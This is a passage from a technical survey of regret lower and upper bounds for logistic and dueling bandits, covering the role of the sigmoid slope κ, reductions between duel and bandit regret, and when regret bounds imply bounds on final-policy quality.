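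**A learner near the best arm learns little about the signs.** If two alternatives differ only in the sign of coordinate i, their log-odds for an arm x differ by 2εxᵢ, and one observation separates them by a relative entropy of order σ̇(x·θ)ε²xᵢ². Relative entropy measures how easily data from one distribution can be told from data from another. To add up the relative entropy, the appendix splits x into the best arm x* and the deviation x − x*.

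The deviations provide information only in proportion to the regret they cause, since for ‖θ‖ ≥ 1

regret ≥ ⅙ Σ σ̇(x·θ) ‖x − x*‖².

This inequality holds for arms anywhere on the sphere. A learner gets more information per answer from arms in the steep middle of the sigmoid, but its regret there is correspondingly larger. If regret is at most d√(T/κ*), the information from deviations, summed over all directions, is at most of order ε²d√(T/κ*) = c₁d. The best arm also has a component of about ε/‖θ‖ in each direction, but the information from these components is of no larger order. The learner therefore gets, on average, only a small constant amount of information about each of the d − 1 signs, however large T is.

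**The learner must get many signs wrong under some alternative.** With so little information, it behaves nearly the same whether a given sign is plus or minus, so an average arm that leans the right way for one sign leans the wrong way for the other. Averaging over all 2^(d−1) alternatives shows that, under at least one of them, the expected number of wrong directions is a constant fraction of d.

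**Wrong directions produce the regret.** In each of them, the average arm differs from the best arm by at least ε/‖θ‖ in that coordinate. Multiplying the squared difference by the cost per round, the number of rounds and the number of wrong directions gives

T · (‖θ‖/κ*) · d · ε²/‖θ‖² = dTε² / (κ*‖θ‖),

up to a constant. Substituting ε² = c₁√(κ*/T) turns this into (d/‖θ‖)√(T/κ*). Flat rewards contribute the factor 1/κ*, and poor information returns a factor of √κ*, because it allows the alternatives to lie further apart.

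The theorem treats ‖θ‖ as a constant, but on the sphere ‖θ‖ is roughly log κ*, so the proven bound is weaker than d√(T/κ*) by a factor of roughly log κ*. The printed constant, 1/(512‖θ₀‖), is also too large, because the last calculation uses two different values of ε². Using a single smaller value of ε² fixes the proof without changing how the bound depends on d, T and κ*.

### Three premises of the proof

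The bound measures reward as a probability, σ(x·θ), and this choice is the only source of the factor 1/κ* in the regret from a mistake. If reward were measured as the latent value x·θ, the same small deviation from the best arm would add about κ* times as much regret, so the bound needs a conversion before it applies to duel regret.

The proof also depends on counting regret in every round. Otherwise, the learner could have low regret without staying near the best arm, and it could test all nine signs in the example before committing, without adding to its regret. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) studies logistic bandits with simple regret, which counts only the final choice. A later section explains how this changes the limits.

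Finally, the arms form a sphere. The best arm is therefore parallel to θ, so playing it gives no information about the remaining directions of θ₀. The sphere also makes the loss grow with the square of the distance from the best arm and puts the best arm where the sigmoid is flattest. A set of feature differences need not have any of these properties, and other sets of arms can be far harder than the sphere.

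### Hard instances with exponentially many arms

Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019), in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*, constructed problems that resemble guessing the code of a lock. Exactly one of N arms is good, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. The good arm returns a 1 with probability at least 1 − 1/N, and every other arm does so with probability at most 1/N. From a failed attempt, the learner learns almost nothing except that the arm it tried is probably not the good one, so it has to try the arms one after another. Dong and colleagues prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least t/4 after t rounds, for all t up to N/2 − 1. With 1,000 arms, the expected regret after 499 rounds is at least about 125.

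In a linear bandit, arms with similar features have similar rewards, so such a problem could not occur with many arms in few dimensions. A steep enough sigmoid, however, can separate the rewards of two similar arms almost completely. Dong and colleagues fit a number of arms exponential in d into d dimensions, while the best arm's log-odds always stay above a fixed fraction of the largest value the problem's scale allows. Regret then grows linearly for exponentially many rounds, which rules out any general guarantee that is polynomial in d, sublinear in T and independent of the slope.

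To measure this difficulty, they define the fragility dimension η as the size of the largest set of possible parameters in which the best arm for each parameter would succeed less than half the time under any of the others. In the lock problem, η = N. If the possible arms and the possible parameters are the same set of unit vectors, η is at most d + 1, because no more than d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can all be at obtuse angles to one another.

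In that favourable case, Dong and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling, which draws a parameter at random from the posterior and plays the best arm for it, has regret of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor, however steep the sigmoid is. This regret is Bayesian, meaning it is averaged over a prior distribution of problems, so unlike a minimax bound, the result does not limit regret on the worst problem. Their general bound is of order √(dηT)/λ when η is at least d, where λ is the best arm's log-odds divided by the scale, minimised over all possible parameters.

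Removing arms can increase η, because the removed arms might have been acceptable under many parameters at once. A learner may therefore face a harder problem with fewer arms.

The lock problems are consistent with the upper bounds of 2020 and 2021. An arm that succeeds with probability at most 1/N makes κ at least about N, so the term κd² exceeds T while the lower bound of t/4 applies. In Abeille and colleagues' terms, every wrong arm is detrimental and the learner is still in the transitory regime. Their d³ bound for the unit ball uses the same geometric fact that limits η to d + 1. The long-term rate d√(T/κ*) therefore does not reliably predict regret in the early rounds unless the arm set is known to have a favourable shape.

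Even on the unit ball, the upper and lower bounds match only after many rounds. The lower bound applies from T = d²κ*, but the long-term term exceeds d³ only after T = d⁴κ*. In the ten-dimensional example, these thresholds are 15,000 and 1.5 million rounds.

### Later improvements

The original OFULog must search a non-convex confidence set in every round, which is slow in general. Abeille and colleagues give a version that replaces this set with a convex one containing all θ whose log-loss is close to the minimum. With finitely many arms, the learner solves one convex problem per arm and keeps the same order of regret. They left open whether an algorithm could reach the optimal rate without reprocessing its past data in each round.

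Later work has addressed this question and extended the rate to other kinds of reward. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) credits Lee and colleagues (2024) and Sawarni and colleagues (2024) with regret of order log T · √(T/κ*) for models that satisfy a self-concordance condition. These include models with binary rewards and with Poisson rewards, such as counts of purchases. But the time and memory that the 2024 methods need in round t grow in proportion to t. The 2025 paper proposes a one-pass update with almost optimal regret.

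The 2020 and 2021 results are weaker in their dependence on the length of θ. The constants in both upper bounds grow roughly like S², where S is the known limit on that length, while the lower bound shrinks like 1/‖θ₀‖. These factors are small beside √κ* when S is very large, because √κ* grows exponentially with S. But at S = 5, √κ* is about 12 and S² is 25, so the guarantees can be loose at moderate reward ranges even though their dependence on d, T and κ* is right.

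For comparisons, Ben Yahmed and colleagues also confine κ to a lower-order term, and their main term contains only the slope at the optimal choice, σ̇*. The main term grows like √(T/σ̇*), so a flatter sigmoid at the optimum would raise it, the opposite of the effect in logistic bandits. This is because they measure regret in latent reward, where flatness makes learning harder without reducing the regret from each mistake. However, the optimal duel pairs the best response with itself, where the slope is always 1/4, so σ̇* contributes only a constant factor.

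## Which lower bounds carry over to duel regret

The logistic-bandit lower bound, d√(T/κ*), applies to regret measured in lost probability. Duel regret is measured in lost latent reward, so the bound does not directly apply to it. A separate argument, in which a bandit learner uses noisy rewards to imitate a rater, shows that duel regret must grow at least like √(dT). The bound rises to d√T if the learner has very many responses to choose from, and neither duel-regret bound contains κ.

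### Converting lost probability into lost latent reward

Near the best arm, a mistake adds about κ* times as much regret in latent reward as in probability. With σ̇* = 1/κ* for the slope at the best arm, the conversion is a division by σ̇*:

d√(σ̇*T) / σ̇* = d√(T/σ̇*).

Suppose that responses have d = 10 features, the learner runs T = 1 million duels, and the reward range is R = 5. The naive reduction, which treats every pair as an arm, uses the slope at the best response against the worst, which is 0.0066, so d√(σ̇*T) is about 815. But the optimal duel pairs the best response with itself, where the slope is 1/4, so the converted figure, d√(T/σ̇*), is 20,000. Both figures leave out constants. At R = 10, the naive figure falls to 67, which wrongly implies that a wider reward range makes duels easier, while the converted figure stays at 20,000.

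The conversion assumes that the learner stays near the optimum, so it does not prove a lower bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues write that a straightforward adaptation of the logistic-bandit proof confirms the dependence on σ̇*, but they do not give the adaptation. For a learner that plays single arms on the unit sphere, it would fail. Suppose this learner knows that θ is close to some vector of length S. It can play arms at right angles to that vector, where the slope is 1/4 and each play loses about S in latent reward. If it plays n times in each of the d − 1 directions and then commits to the arm that looks best, its total latent regret is about

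(d − 1)(nS + 2T/(nS)).

The best choice of n makes this about 2.8(d − 1)√T, however flat the sigmoid is at the best arm, so a lower bound of d√(T/σ̇*) cannot hold there. This problem does not arise for duels, because the sigmoid is steepest at the optimal pair, but a lower bound for duels still needs its own proof.

Older work on dueling bandits uses a third unit, in which a response's regret is the best response's probability of beating it minus 1/2. Saha's *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021) shows that this measure and duel regret agree up to constant factors when rewards are at most 1. A small reward gap g counts as about g/4 in the older unit and a gap of 10 counts as almost 1/2, so at a reward range of R = 10, duel regret is between 4 and 20 times the older measure. The upper factor grows in proportion to R rather than exponentially because the older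 measure compares every response with the best one.

### Imitating a rater with noisy rewards

Saha proves a lower bound for duels by turning any dueling algorithm into an algorithm for an ordinary linear bandit, in which the learner pulls one arm at a time and sees its reward plus noise. The noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28. Each round of the dueling algorithm then takes three steps:

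1. The dueling algorithm proposes two responses, a and a'.
2. The bandit learner pulls both, one after the other, and observes two noisy rewards.
3. It tells the dueling algorithm that the response with the larger noisy reward won.

These answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If ε has a standard Gumbel distribution, then e^(−ε) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens once per minute on average. Adding a reward r to the noise changes the waiting time to e^(−(r + ε)), which corresponds to an event that happens e^r times per minute. The larger noisy reward has the shorter waiting time. Of two such events with rates e^r and e^r', the first happens sooner with probability

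e^r / (e^r + e^r') = σ(r − r').

The dueling algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the imitation from a real rater. The learner's regret adds the shortfalls of both responses in a duel, while duel regret averages them, so its regret over 2T pulls is exactly twice the duel regret over T duels. If every bandit algorithm has regret of at least L(2T) on some problem, every dueling algorithm has duel regret of at least L(2T)/2 on some problem. Ailon and colleagues used a coin toss to get the same factor of two for the linear link, and Gumbel noise makes the construction exact for the sigmoid.

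The argument needs a lower bound for bandits with Gumbel noise. Saha takes one from *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (2011), by Chu and colleagues, without arguing that it holds for this noise. The missing step is easy to supply. Lower-bound proofs of this kind depend on how easily a small change δ in a reward can be detected from the data. For Gumbel noise, the relative entropy between the original and the shifted distribution is e^δ − 1 − δ, which for small δ is about δ²/2, the same as for normal noise with variance 1. A proof for normal noise that works through relative entropy therefore carries over, up to constants.

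The simulation shows that T duels contain no more information than 2T noisy rewards, but may contain far less. When two responses have equal rewards, the label keeps half of the information the two noisy rewards contained about the gap. At a gap of 5, it keeps about 1/75. The lower bound does not account for this loss, so it would contain no κ even if saturated comparisons did force a learner to incur more regret.

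### Why a fixed opponent does not give a lower bound

Pásztor and colleagues observed that if the second response is always a reference with a known reward of 0, each duel is a round of a logistic bandit. Logistic bandits then look like a special case of dueling bandits, so there seems to be a shorter argument that their lower bounds apply to duels.

A lower bound for a learner that must always duel a fixed reference places no limit on a learner that can choose both candidates. The bound applies only to the algorithms the learner could use, and fixing the opponent rules out most of them, including any that do better. Suppose the reference has reward 0 and two candidates have rewards 10 and 10.5. Against the reference, the candidates lose about once in 22,000 and once in 36,000 duels, so telling them apart takes around a million duels for each. If the learner can compare them directly, the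 better one wins 62% of the time, and fewer than a hundred duels give a good indication of which it is.

Upper bounds do carry over in this direction, since a learner that can choose any opponent can always choose the reference. The Gumbel simulation avoids the difficulty because it starts from an arbitrary dueling algorithm and allows any pairs it selects.

### Why one lower bound is √(dT) and another is d√T

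Saha's theorem covers a learner that receives a new set of K responses in each round and compares two of them. For any T of at least d², some sequence of these sets forces a duel regret of order √(dT). Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove a lower bound of order d√T when the feature vectors of the available responses fill the unit ball. Their bound requires T to be at least 72d²/B² and at least d, where B limits the length of θ. With d = 10 and T = 1 million, √(dT) is about 3,200 and d√T is 10,000.

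The bounds differ because the ball offers many more responses. If a learner spreads T duels evenly over d directions, its estimate of a typical reward gap has an error of about √(d/T). When a round offers only two responses, a wrong choice caused by this error adds about √(d/T) to the regret, which comes to about √(dT) over T rounds. This requires the pair to change from round to round. If every round offered the same two responses, the learner would need to estimate only one gap, and its regret would be of order √T.

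In the ball, the learner has to get all d coordinates right at once. Suppose every weight in θ is either +Δ or −Δ, with Δ about √(d/T), which is too small for the learner to infer the signs reliably from the data. The best response has components of ±1/√d, with signs matching the weights. Each wrong sign adds about Δ/√d = 1/√T to the regret per round, so if a constant fraction of the d signs are wrong, the total regret over T rounds is of order d√T.

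An upper bound from Saha connects the two cases. Her algorithm Sta'D keeps a set of promising responses and drops those that others clearly beat. Its regret is at most of order κ√(dT log K). When K is 2^d, log K is proportional to d, so for fixed κ the bound grows as d√T, as Li, Zhao and Gu point out. With 1,024 responses in the example, √(dT log K) is 8,300. But Sta'D begins with random duels, whose prescribed number grows as κ^4. For d = 10, the constants in the theorem require more than 100 million of these duels, even though θ has length at most 1, so the guarantee applies only to extremely long runs.

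Li, Zhao and Gu also compare their result with an earlier lower bound by Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022). They describe that bound as smaller by a factor of √d for the ball. At one point they quote Saha's lower bound as d√T, but the bound in her theorem is √(dT).

### A direct proof without Gumbel noise

Saha also considers a learner that can show a rater more than two responses at once and see which one the rater likes best. The lower bound remains √(dT), so larger sets do not improve the rate. The proof also applies to ordinary duels and uses neither the simulation nor the borrowed bound.

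A lower bound of order √(dT) holds for duel regret. In the hard case, there are d responses, each with its own feature, and all have the same reward except for one, unknown to the learner, which is better by ε. A duel without the better response is a fair coin toss and reveals nothing about it. The better response beats any other with probability about 1/2 + ε/4, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² such duels to detect the difference. Each duel involves at most two of the d responses, so an average response takes part in at most 2T/d duels. If ε is a small multiple of √(d/T), this is too few, and the learner often fails to find the better response. Every round in which the learner does not pair that response with itself adds at least ε/2 to the regret, so the total is of order εT, which is of order √(dT).

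(Saha sets the common reward to 0.5, which makes θ longer than the paper's limit of 1 when d exceeds 4. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward repairs this without changing any comparison.)

The constant in this theorem is small. The proven bound is √(dT)/304, which is about 10 in the example, compared with 3,200 for √(dT) alone. Most of the difference comes from a loose estimate of the relative entropy. For duels, the exact value is log cosh(ε/2), which is at most ε²/8. Using it in the same proof raises the bound to about 280.

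In that version of the proof, the better response leads by only about 0.002. The problem is hard because the rewards are almost equal, and none of the comparisons is saturated. If the class also allows problems with widely spread rewards, it still contains these near-ties, so the bound keeps the same value. The bound therefore applies to every reward range, but it cannot show whether a wide range causes additional regret.

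### Earlier algorithms and the factor κ

Most early upper bounds for duels contain κ as a factor. Saha's other algorithm, MaxInP, keeps the responses that could still be the best and compares the two whose reward gap is most uncertain. Its confidence set uses the smallest slope for every comparison, which multiplies the regret by κ. CoLSTIM, by Bengs and colleagues, picks one response greedily and then a competitive challenger.

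Li, Zhao and Gu use a form of Thompson sampling that draws two weight vectors independently from a distribution favouring vectors that fit the data well and predict high rewards. The algorithm then compares the two vectors' best responses. They state the regret as d√T because they treat B, the limit on the length of θ, as a constant. Ben Yahmed and colleagues make the dependence on B explicit and list all three algorithms at κd√T. The claim that these algorithms are optimal therefore holds only for a fixed reward range.

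The table compares these bounds with the bound for GINOP, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, for d = 10, T = 1 million and R = 5, which makes κ about 150. It leaves out logarithms and most constants. No learner's duel regret can exceed 5 million in this setting.

| Result | Order of duel regret | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP, CoLSTIM, and Li, Zhao and Gu | κd√T | 1,500,000 |
| GINOP | 2d√T + κd³ | 170,000 |
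| Lower bound on the unit ball | d√T | 10,000 |

### How GINOP confines κ to a lower-order term

GINOP's rule, which maximises the two estimated rewards plus the uncertainty ω about their gap, limits the regret of each round. The chosen pair (a, a') scores at least as high as the pairs (a*, a') and (a, a*), where a* is the best response. As long as the true rewards lie in the confidence set, these two inequalities together imply

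average shortfall of a and a' ≤ ω(a, a').

A duel can therefore only have a large regret if the learner is also very uncertain about its gap.

The factor κ would return if many of these duels were saturated, since the learner's uncertainty would then shrink slowly. But two good responses cannot be far apart. If the average shortfall of a pair is ρ, the gap between the two responses is at most 2ρ. The slope of the sigmoid changes at a rate of at most 1/4, so

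σ̇(gap) ≥ 1/4 − ρ/2.

With an average shortfall of 0.1, for example, the slope is at least 0.2. Saturated duels occur only in rounds with a large regret, and the proof bounds the contribution of those rounds separately. For linear rewards, the result is a regret of order

d√(T/σ̇*) + κd³, with σ̇* = 1/4.

The first term matches the lower bound of Li, Zhao and Gu in its dependence on d and T.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues also cover nonlinear rewards, where the number of features no longer measures how much there is to learn. They start from the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. This is the length of the longest sequence of choices in which a learner that had predicted all the earlier ones well could still be wrong about each new one. With linear rewards it is about d, up to a logarithm, because a learner that knows the gaps in d independent directions can combine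 them to get every other gap.

The original eluder dimension measures surprise by the squared error, which does not suit the sigmoid. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that *Eluder dimension: localise it!* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) proves that an eluder dimension computed over a whole class of generalized linear models must grow with κ. GINOP's analysis instead uses a locally sensitive eluder dimension, which counts an error e in a reward gap as σ̇e². Mistaking a gap of 10 for 11 then hardly counts as a surprise, since almost no comparison would reveal the error. For linear rewards, this dimension is again about d, with no factor of κ. The algorithm never has to compute it because only the proof uses it.

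Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which computes the dimension only over models close to the true one and separately counts the rounds in which the learner's model is not yet close. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that the bound on this count is wrong. The definition of "close" requires accurate predictions for every arm, but the proof counts only the rounds with an inaccurate prediction for the arm the learner played. A learner may never play an obviously bad arm, so its prediction for that arm could stay inaccurate forever, and the correct count could grow in proportion to T. This objection does not affect the result that the global dimension grows with κ, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues also use.

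For rewards described by a kernel, the information gain γ replaces d. It measures the effective number of different directions the kernel allows, and for a linear kernel it is about d log T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list the earlier bounds as κ²γ√T for Pásztor and colleagues and (γT)^(3/4) for Xu and colleagues (2024). They credit Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, with first removing the dependence on κ, using an algorithm that works in phases. GINOP's bound is of order γ√T + κγ³. It therefore improves on Kayal and colleagues mainly by being more general, and also by using a rule that picks both responses in one step.

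### Are preferences as efficient as direct rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. This is right for the long-run rate, since regret is of order d√T with either duels or noisy linear rewards, but the comparison also depends on how noisy the direct rewards are. The Gumbel simulation shows that a duel gives at most as much information as two scores whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.28 reward units. If raters could score responses with a noise standard deviation of only 0.1 units, direct rewards would give much lower regret than duels.

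The lower-order term κd³ also exceeds the main term, 2d√T, until √T = κd²/2. With κ = 22,000 and d = 10, κd³ equals 22 million, and the main term reaches that only after about 10¹² duels, ignoring the omitted constants. A learner can lose at most 10 per duel, so the guarantee is weaker than this trivial bound for about the first 2.2 million duels. At R = 5, κd³ still accounts for 150,000 of the 170,000 in the table.

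The true regret may be much smaller. For linear rewards, the usual calculation with confidence ellipsoids would give κd² instead of κd³, lowering the crossover to about 10¹⁰ duels. Neither of the lower bounds above has a term that grows with κ, so the remaining factor of κ could come from the proof rather than the problem. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not show that any learner must incur it.

The paper's experiments compare GINOP with earlier algorithms on 30 arms over 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 trials. With linear rewards and 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and the algorithm of Li, Zhao and Gu. It also beat two neural-network methods on a cosine-shaped reward. The paper attributes the advantage to GINOP's better dependence on κ, but the linear experiments do not isolate this cause. They keep rewards between −2 and 2 throughout, so κ is at most about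 57. GINOP also picks pairs differently from its competitors, which could explain the result equally well. The theory gives no useful prediction for 2,000 rounds either, since κd³ is about 57,000 for 10 features and no learner's regret could exceed 8,000.

The kernel experiment is more informative about κ. Its reward is the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local optima, and the printed formula gives gaps of up to about 12 between the 30 arms. Unless the function was rescaled, κ is in the hundreds of thousands. GINOP and the phased algorithm of Kayal and colleagues are the two methods without κ in the main term of their regret bounds. They had similar regret, and both did clearly better than the methods of Pásztor and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment used only one reward function, and the four algorithms differ in more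 than their treatment of κ.

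## Why a regret lower bound does not bound the quality of the final policy

Duel regret adds up the losses of all T rounds, including rounds in which the learner shows a rater a weak response to learn something. The suboptimality gap of the final policy ignores those losses, so Das and colleagues write that the regret lower bounds for dueling and logistic bandits do not apply to it. That is true of the bounds as stated, but some of their proofs still apply. A proof carries over if it uses a problem that no choice of T comparisons can solve. It does not carry over if T comparisons would be enough but the informative ones lose a lot of reward.

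### From low regret to a good policy

A learner with low regret can always output a good policy. In an ordinary bandit, it can pick one of its T rounds at random and recommend the arm it played in that round. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, point out that the expected gap between this arm and the best one then equals the expected regret divided by T. In a dueling bandit, the learner can pick a random round and recommend either of the two responses it compared, with equal probability. Duel regret adds up the average shortfall of each pair, so the expected gap is again the regret divided by T. For instance, a duel regret of 170,000 over a million duels gives a policy with an expected gap of 0.17.

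If rewards are linear and the feature vectors fill a ball, the learner can instead recommend the average of all the vectors it played. This vector's reward equals the average reward of the vectors played, so the same guarantee holds without randomness.

With prompts, the argument also requires each round's prompt to come from the same distribution as later users' prompts. The learner chooses a rule for answering prompts before each round, and the regret increases by that rule's loss on the round's prompt. Under this condition, the expected increase equals the rule's average loss in use. If a developer instead selects unusual prompts for labelling, the regret measures the rule's performance only on unusual prompts.

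This conversion turns a lower bound on the gap into a lower bound on regret. Suppose that for every learner there is some problem on which its expected gap after a million rounds is at least 0.01. Then every learner must also have a regret of at least 10,000 on some problem, because otherwise choosing the policy from one of its rounds at random would give an expected gap below 0.01 on every problem.

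A lower bound on regret does not imply that the final policy is poor. A regret of at least 10,000 over a million rounds means only that the average loss per round is at least 0.01. A learner that loses 1 in every round satisfies this bound, yet it may have collected enough information to choose a nearly perfect policy at the end. Learning in which only the final choice counts is called pure exploration.

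### Low regret can make the final choice worse

Bubeck and colleagues use cosmetics testing to motivate pure exploration. In a trial for a severe disease, giving any patient the worse treatment is a serious loss. A manufacturer testing a skin cream cares mainly about the cream it will sell after the test.

Suppose the manufacturer knows that its established cream works for half of all users, and that a new cream works for either 40% or 60%. In each of T rounds it gives one volunteer one of the two creams, and the wrong cream adds 0.1 to its regret. Let N be the average number of volunteers who get the new cream when it is the worse one. Only these volunteers provide any evidence about which case is true, and each contributes a relative entropy of 0.081. A standard inequality then limits every yes-or-no decision that depends on the results:

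P(wrong if the new cream is worse) + P(wrong if it is better) ≥ ½ e^(−0.081N).

One such decision is whether to give the new cream to more than half of the volunteers. A wrong decision adds at least 0.05T to the regret. To keep the regret of order log T in both cases, the manufacturer must therefore make the right-hand side fall roughly like 1/T, so N must be at least about 12 ln T. When the new cream is worse, the regret is then at least about 1.2 ln T.

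The inequality also applies to the final recommendation. With T = 1,000, a manufacturer that keeps N near 12 ln T gives the worse cream to about 85 volunteers and has a regret of 8.5. In one of the two cases, its probability of recommending the wrong cream is at least 1 in 4,000. A manufacturer that only explores gives the new cream to all 1,000 volunteers. Its regret is 100 if the new cream is worse, but its probability of a wrong recommendation is at most e^(−0.02T), or about 2 in a billion.

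Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version for three or more arms with 0/1 rewards. If a learner guarantees a regret of order ε(n) after n rounds on every problem, then for any set of distinct success probabilities below 1, some ordering of the arms gives

expected gap ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−Dε(n)),

where Δ is the difference between the best two arms and D depends on the arms. A learner whose regret grows like log n therefore cannot reduce its gap faster than some power of 1/n, while playing all arms equally often reduces it exponentially. The proof considers the unlucky case in which the best and the worst arm have both returned nothing but zeros. The data then do not distinguish the two arms, and this case is more likely if the learner has played them rarely. The ordering matters because a learner that always recommends the first arm would have no gap whenever that arm happened to be the best.

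The theorem describes what happens after many rounds. With a small or moderate number of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues find that some strategies designed for low regret recommend better arms than equal exploration does. Equal exploration spends as many rounds on clearly inferior arms as on those close to the best. Successive Rejects avoids this by dropping one arm in each of K − 1 phases, where K is the number of arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that its gap is of order e^(−cn/(H ln K)), where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior arms and Δᵢ is the shortfall of arm i. One arm 0.1 behind the best adds 100 to H, while eight arms 0.5 behind add only 32 in total.

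### Near-ties are hard for every learner

The exponential rates hold for a fixed problem as T grows, whereas a minimax bound concerns the hardest problem for a given T. Suppose the new cream's success rate is either above or below 50% by 1/(3√T). In at least one of these two cases, a trial with T volunteers has at least a 10% chance of producing the wrong recommendation. The worst-case gap is then of order 1/√T, which matches the usual regret rate of √T divided by T. The tension that Bubeck and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that regret bounds and policy bounds have different minimax rates.

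The direct proof of Saha's lower bound for duels also relies on a near-tie. One response is better than the others by a small multiple of √(d/T), and T duels are too few to find it, even for an algorithm that only explores. The final policy will often give one of the other responses, so its expected gap is of order √(d/T). The lower bound on duel regret, √(dT), is T times as large, so this proof gives lower bounds on both the regret and the final policy's expected gap.

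### On a sphere, exploration gives a much better policy

In a linear bandit whose arms are all unit vectors in d dimensions, playing x returns x·θ plus noise with variance 1. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) proves that every learner's regret in this setting is at least of order d√T, and that a policy alternating between exploration and exploitation achieves this rate. With d = 10 and T = 1 million, d√T is 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

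A pure explorer can play each of the d coordinate directions T/d times. Its estimate of each weight then has a variance of d/T, and the squared errors add up to d²/T, or 0.0001. It recommends the arm in the direction of the estimate θ̂.

As in the logistic-bandit proof, playing x instead of the best arm x* loses ½‖θ‖ ‖x − x*‖² in latent reward, so the loss from a slightly wrong direction is quadratic. The distance between the two arms is about the error at right angles to θ divided by ‖θ‖. Errors in the other d − 1 directions contribute (d − 1)d/T to the expected squared error, so the expected gap is about

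d(d − 1)/(2‖θ‖T).

For ‖θ‖ = 1, this is 0.000045, more than 200 times smaller than 0.01. The gap falls like d²/T rather than d/√T, even though the regret lower bound is correct.

The quadratic loss is also why alternating phases can achieve a regret of order d√T. Suppose in cycle k a learner plays each of the d directions once and then plays the arm that looks best k times. The exploratory plays lose about d in total. By then, the best-looking arm loses about d/(2k) per play, so playing it k times loses about d/2. Each cycle therefore adds about 1.5d to the regret, and T rounds contain about √(2T) cycles, so the total is about 2d√T. If the loss were proportional to the error instead of its square, this schedule's regret would grow like T^(3/4).

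The table compares the two learners in the ten-dimensional example.

| Learner and final choice | Cumulative regret | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating phases, arm from a random round | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| Alternating phases, best-looking arm at the end | 20,000 | 0.003 |
| Pure exploration, best-looking arm at the end | 1,000,000 | 0.000045 |

The alternating learner makes only about 14,000 exploratory plays, so it knows the direction of θ much less precisely at the end.

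These figures require θ to have a moderate length. The explorer's gap grows as ‖θ‖ shrinks, until ‖θ‖ is about d/√T. Below that length the explorer cannot find the direction of θ, but its gap is small because no two arms differ by more than 2‖θ‖. If the class of problems includes weights this close to zero, the worst-case gap is of order d/√T even on the sphere. The lower bound of Li, Zhao and Gu for duels on the unit ball uses such problems, with θ of length about d/√T. Its rate therefore has a counterpart for policy quality if the class contains problems in which all responses are almost equally good.

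### The proof step that fails for an explorer

The local lower bound of Abeille and colleagues applies to problems close to any chosen θ₀, so it doesn't require the weights to be near zero. But its proof relies on the fact that low regret keeps the learner near the best arm, where it learns little about the signs in the other d − 1 directions.

A pure explorer can have regret of order T, so it doesn't have to play near the best arm. It can play the d − 1 directions themselves, and the information it gets about each sign then grows like √T instead of staying constant.

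In the earlier ten-dimensional example, with T = 1.5 million, the hardest problems had nine unknown coordinates of ±0.21. A learner that tries to keep its regret low can play each of the nine directions only about 90 times before testing the signs adds as much regret as ignoring them. The arm for one coordinate returns a 1 either 55.2% or 44.8% of the time, depending on the sign. A learner that only explores can play each direction about 167,000 times, which makes it practically certain to get the sign right.

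The other steps of the proof still hold. Wrong signs would still produce the stated loss, but the proof no longer shows that the explorer gets them wrong.

### On a hypercube, every wrong sign has a linear cost

The 2024 version of the paper by Das and colleagues had a lower bound only for learners that sample prompts uniformly at random. The version published in 2025 adds a bound for every way of choosing prompts and responses. Under this bound, some problem forces a gap of order d/√T when the responses form a d-dimensional hypercube.

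In this problem, each of the d features of a response is either −½ or ½. Each weight in θ is either −1/√T or 1/√T, so each feature of the best response has the same sign as its weight. A final policy loses 1/√T for each feature whose sign it gets wrong.

Two parameters that differ in a single sign are hard to tell apart. The reward gap in a duel differs between them by at most 2/√T, and each label contributes a relative entropy of at most one eighth of the square of this difference. Over T duels, the total is at most ½. The inequality from the cream example, with ½ in place of 0.081N, shows that the probabilities of a wrong sign under the two parameters sum to at least ½e^(−1/2), or 0.30. Averaged over all 2^d parameters, each feature therefore has the wrong sign with probability at least 0.15. Some parameter then gives an expected gap of at least

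0.15 d/√T.

(The proof sketch in the paper charges 2/√T for a wrong sign, which is twice the actual loss, so its constant of 0.30 should be 0.15.)

With d = 10 and T = 1 million, the bound is 0.0015. The proof places no limit on the learner's regret, so the bound also applies to a learner that only explores. The features in this problem have length √d/2, while the upper bound in the same paper assumes a length of at most 1. Shrinking the features and enlarging the weights in proportion removes this mismatch.

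The weights in this example are close to zero, as in the hard case on the sphere, but here a longer θ does not help. If we add one more feature whose weight is known to be 1, the learner on the hypercube still has to choose a sign for each of the other d features separately, and each wrong sign still adds 1/√T to the loss. On the sphere, the best arm would then point almost entirely along the known feature, so a wrong sign in another direction would tilt the final arm only slightly, and the resulting loss would be of order 1/T.

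| Responses | One fixed problem with clearly nonzero weights | Hardest problem with ‖θ‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | d²/T | d²/T |
| Hypercube | falls exponentially in T | d/√T |

On the sphere, the best response changes gradually with θ, so a small error in the estimate produces a small error in the choice. The loss scales with the product of these two errors, which makes it quadratic in the estimation error. On the hypercube, the best response jumps from one corner to another when a weight changes sign, so an explorer loses nothing on a weight unless it gets the sign wrong, in which case the loss is proportional to the weight's size. The shape of the response set therefore determines whether the rate d√T for regret has a counterpart d/√T for policy quality.

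### The same trade-off in duels

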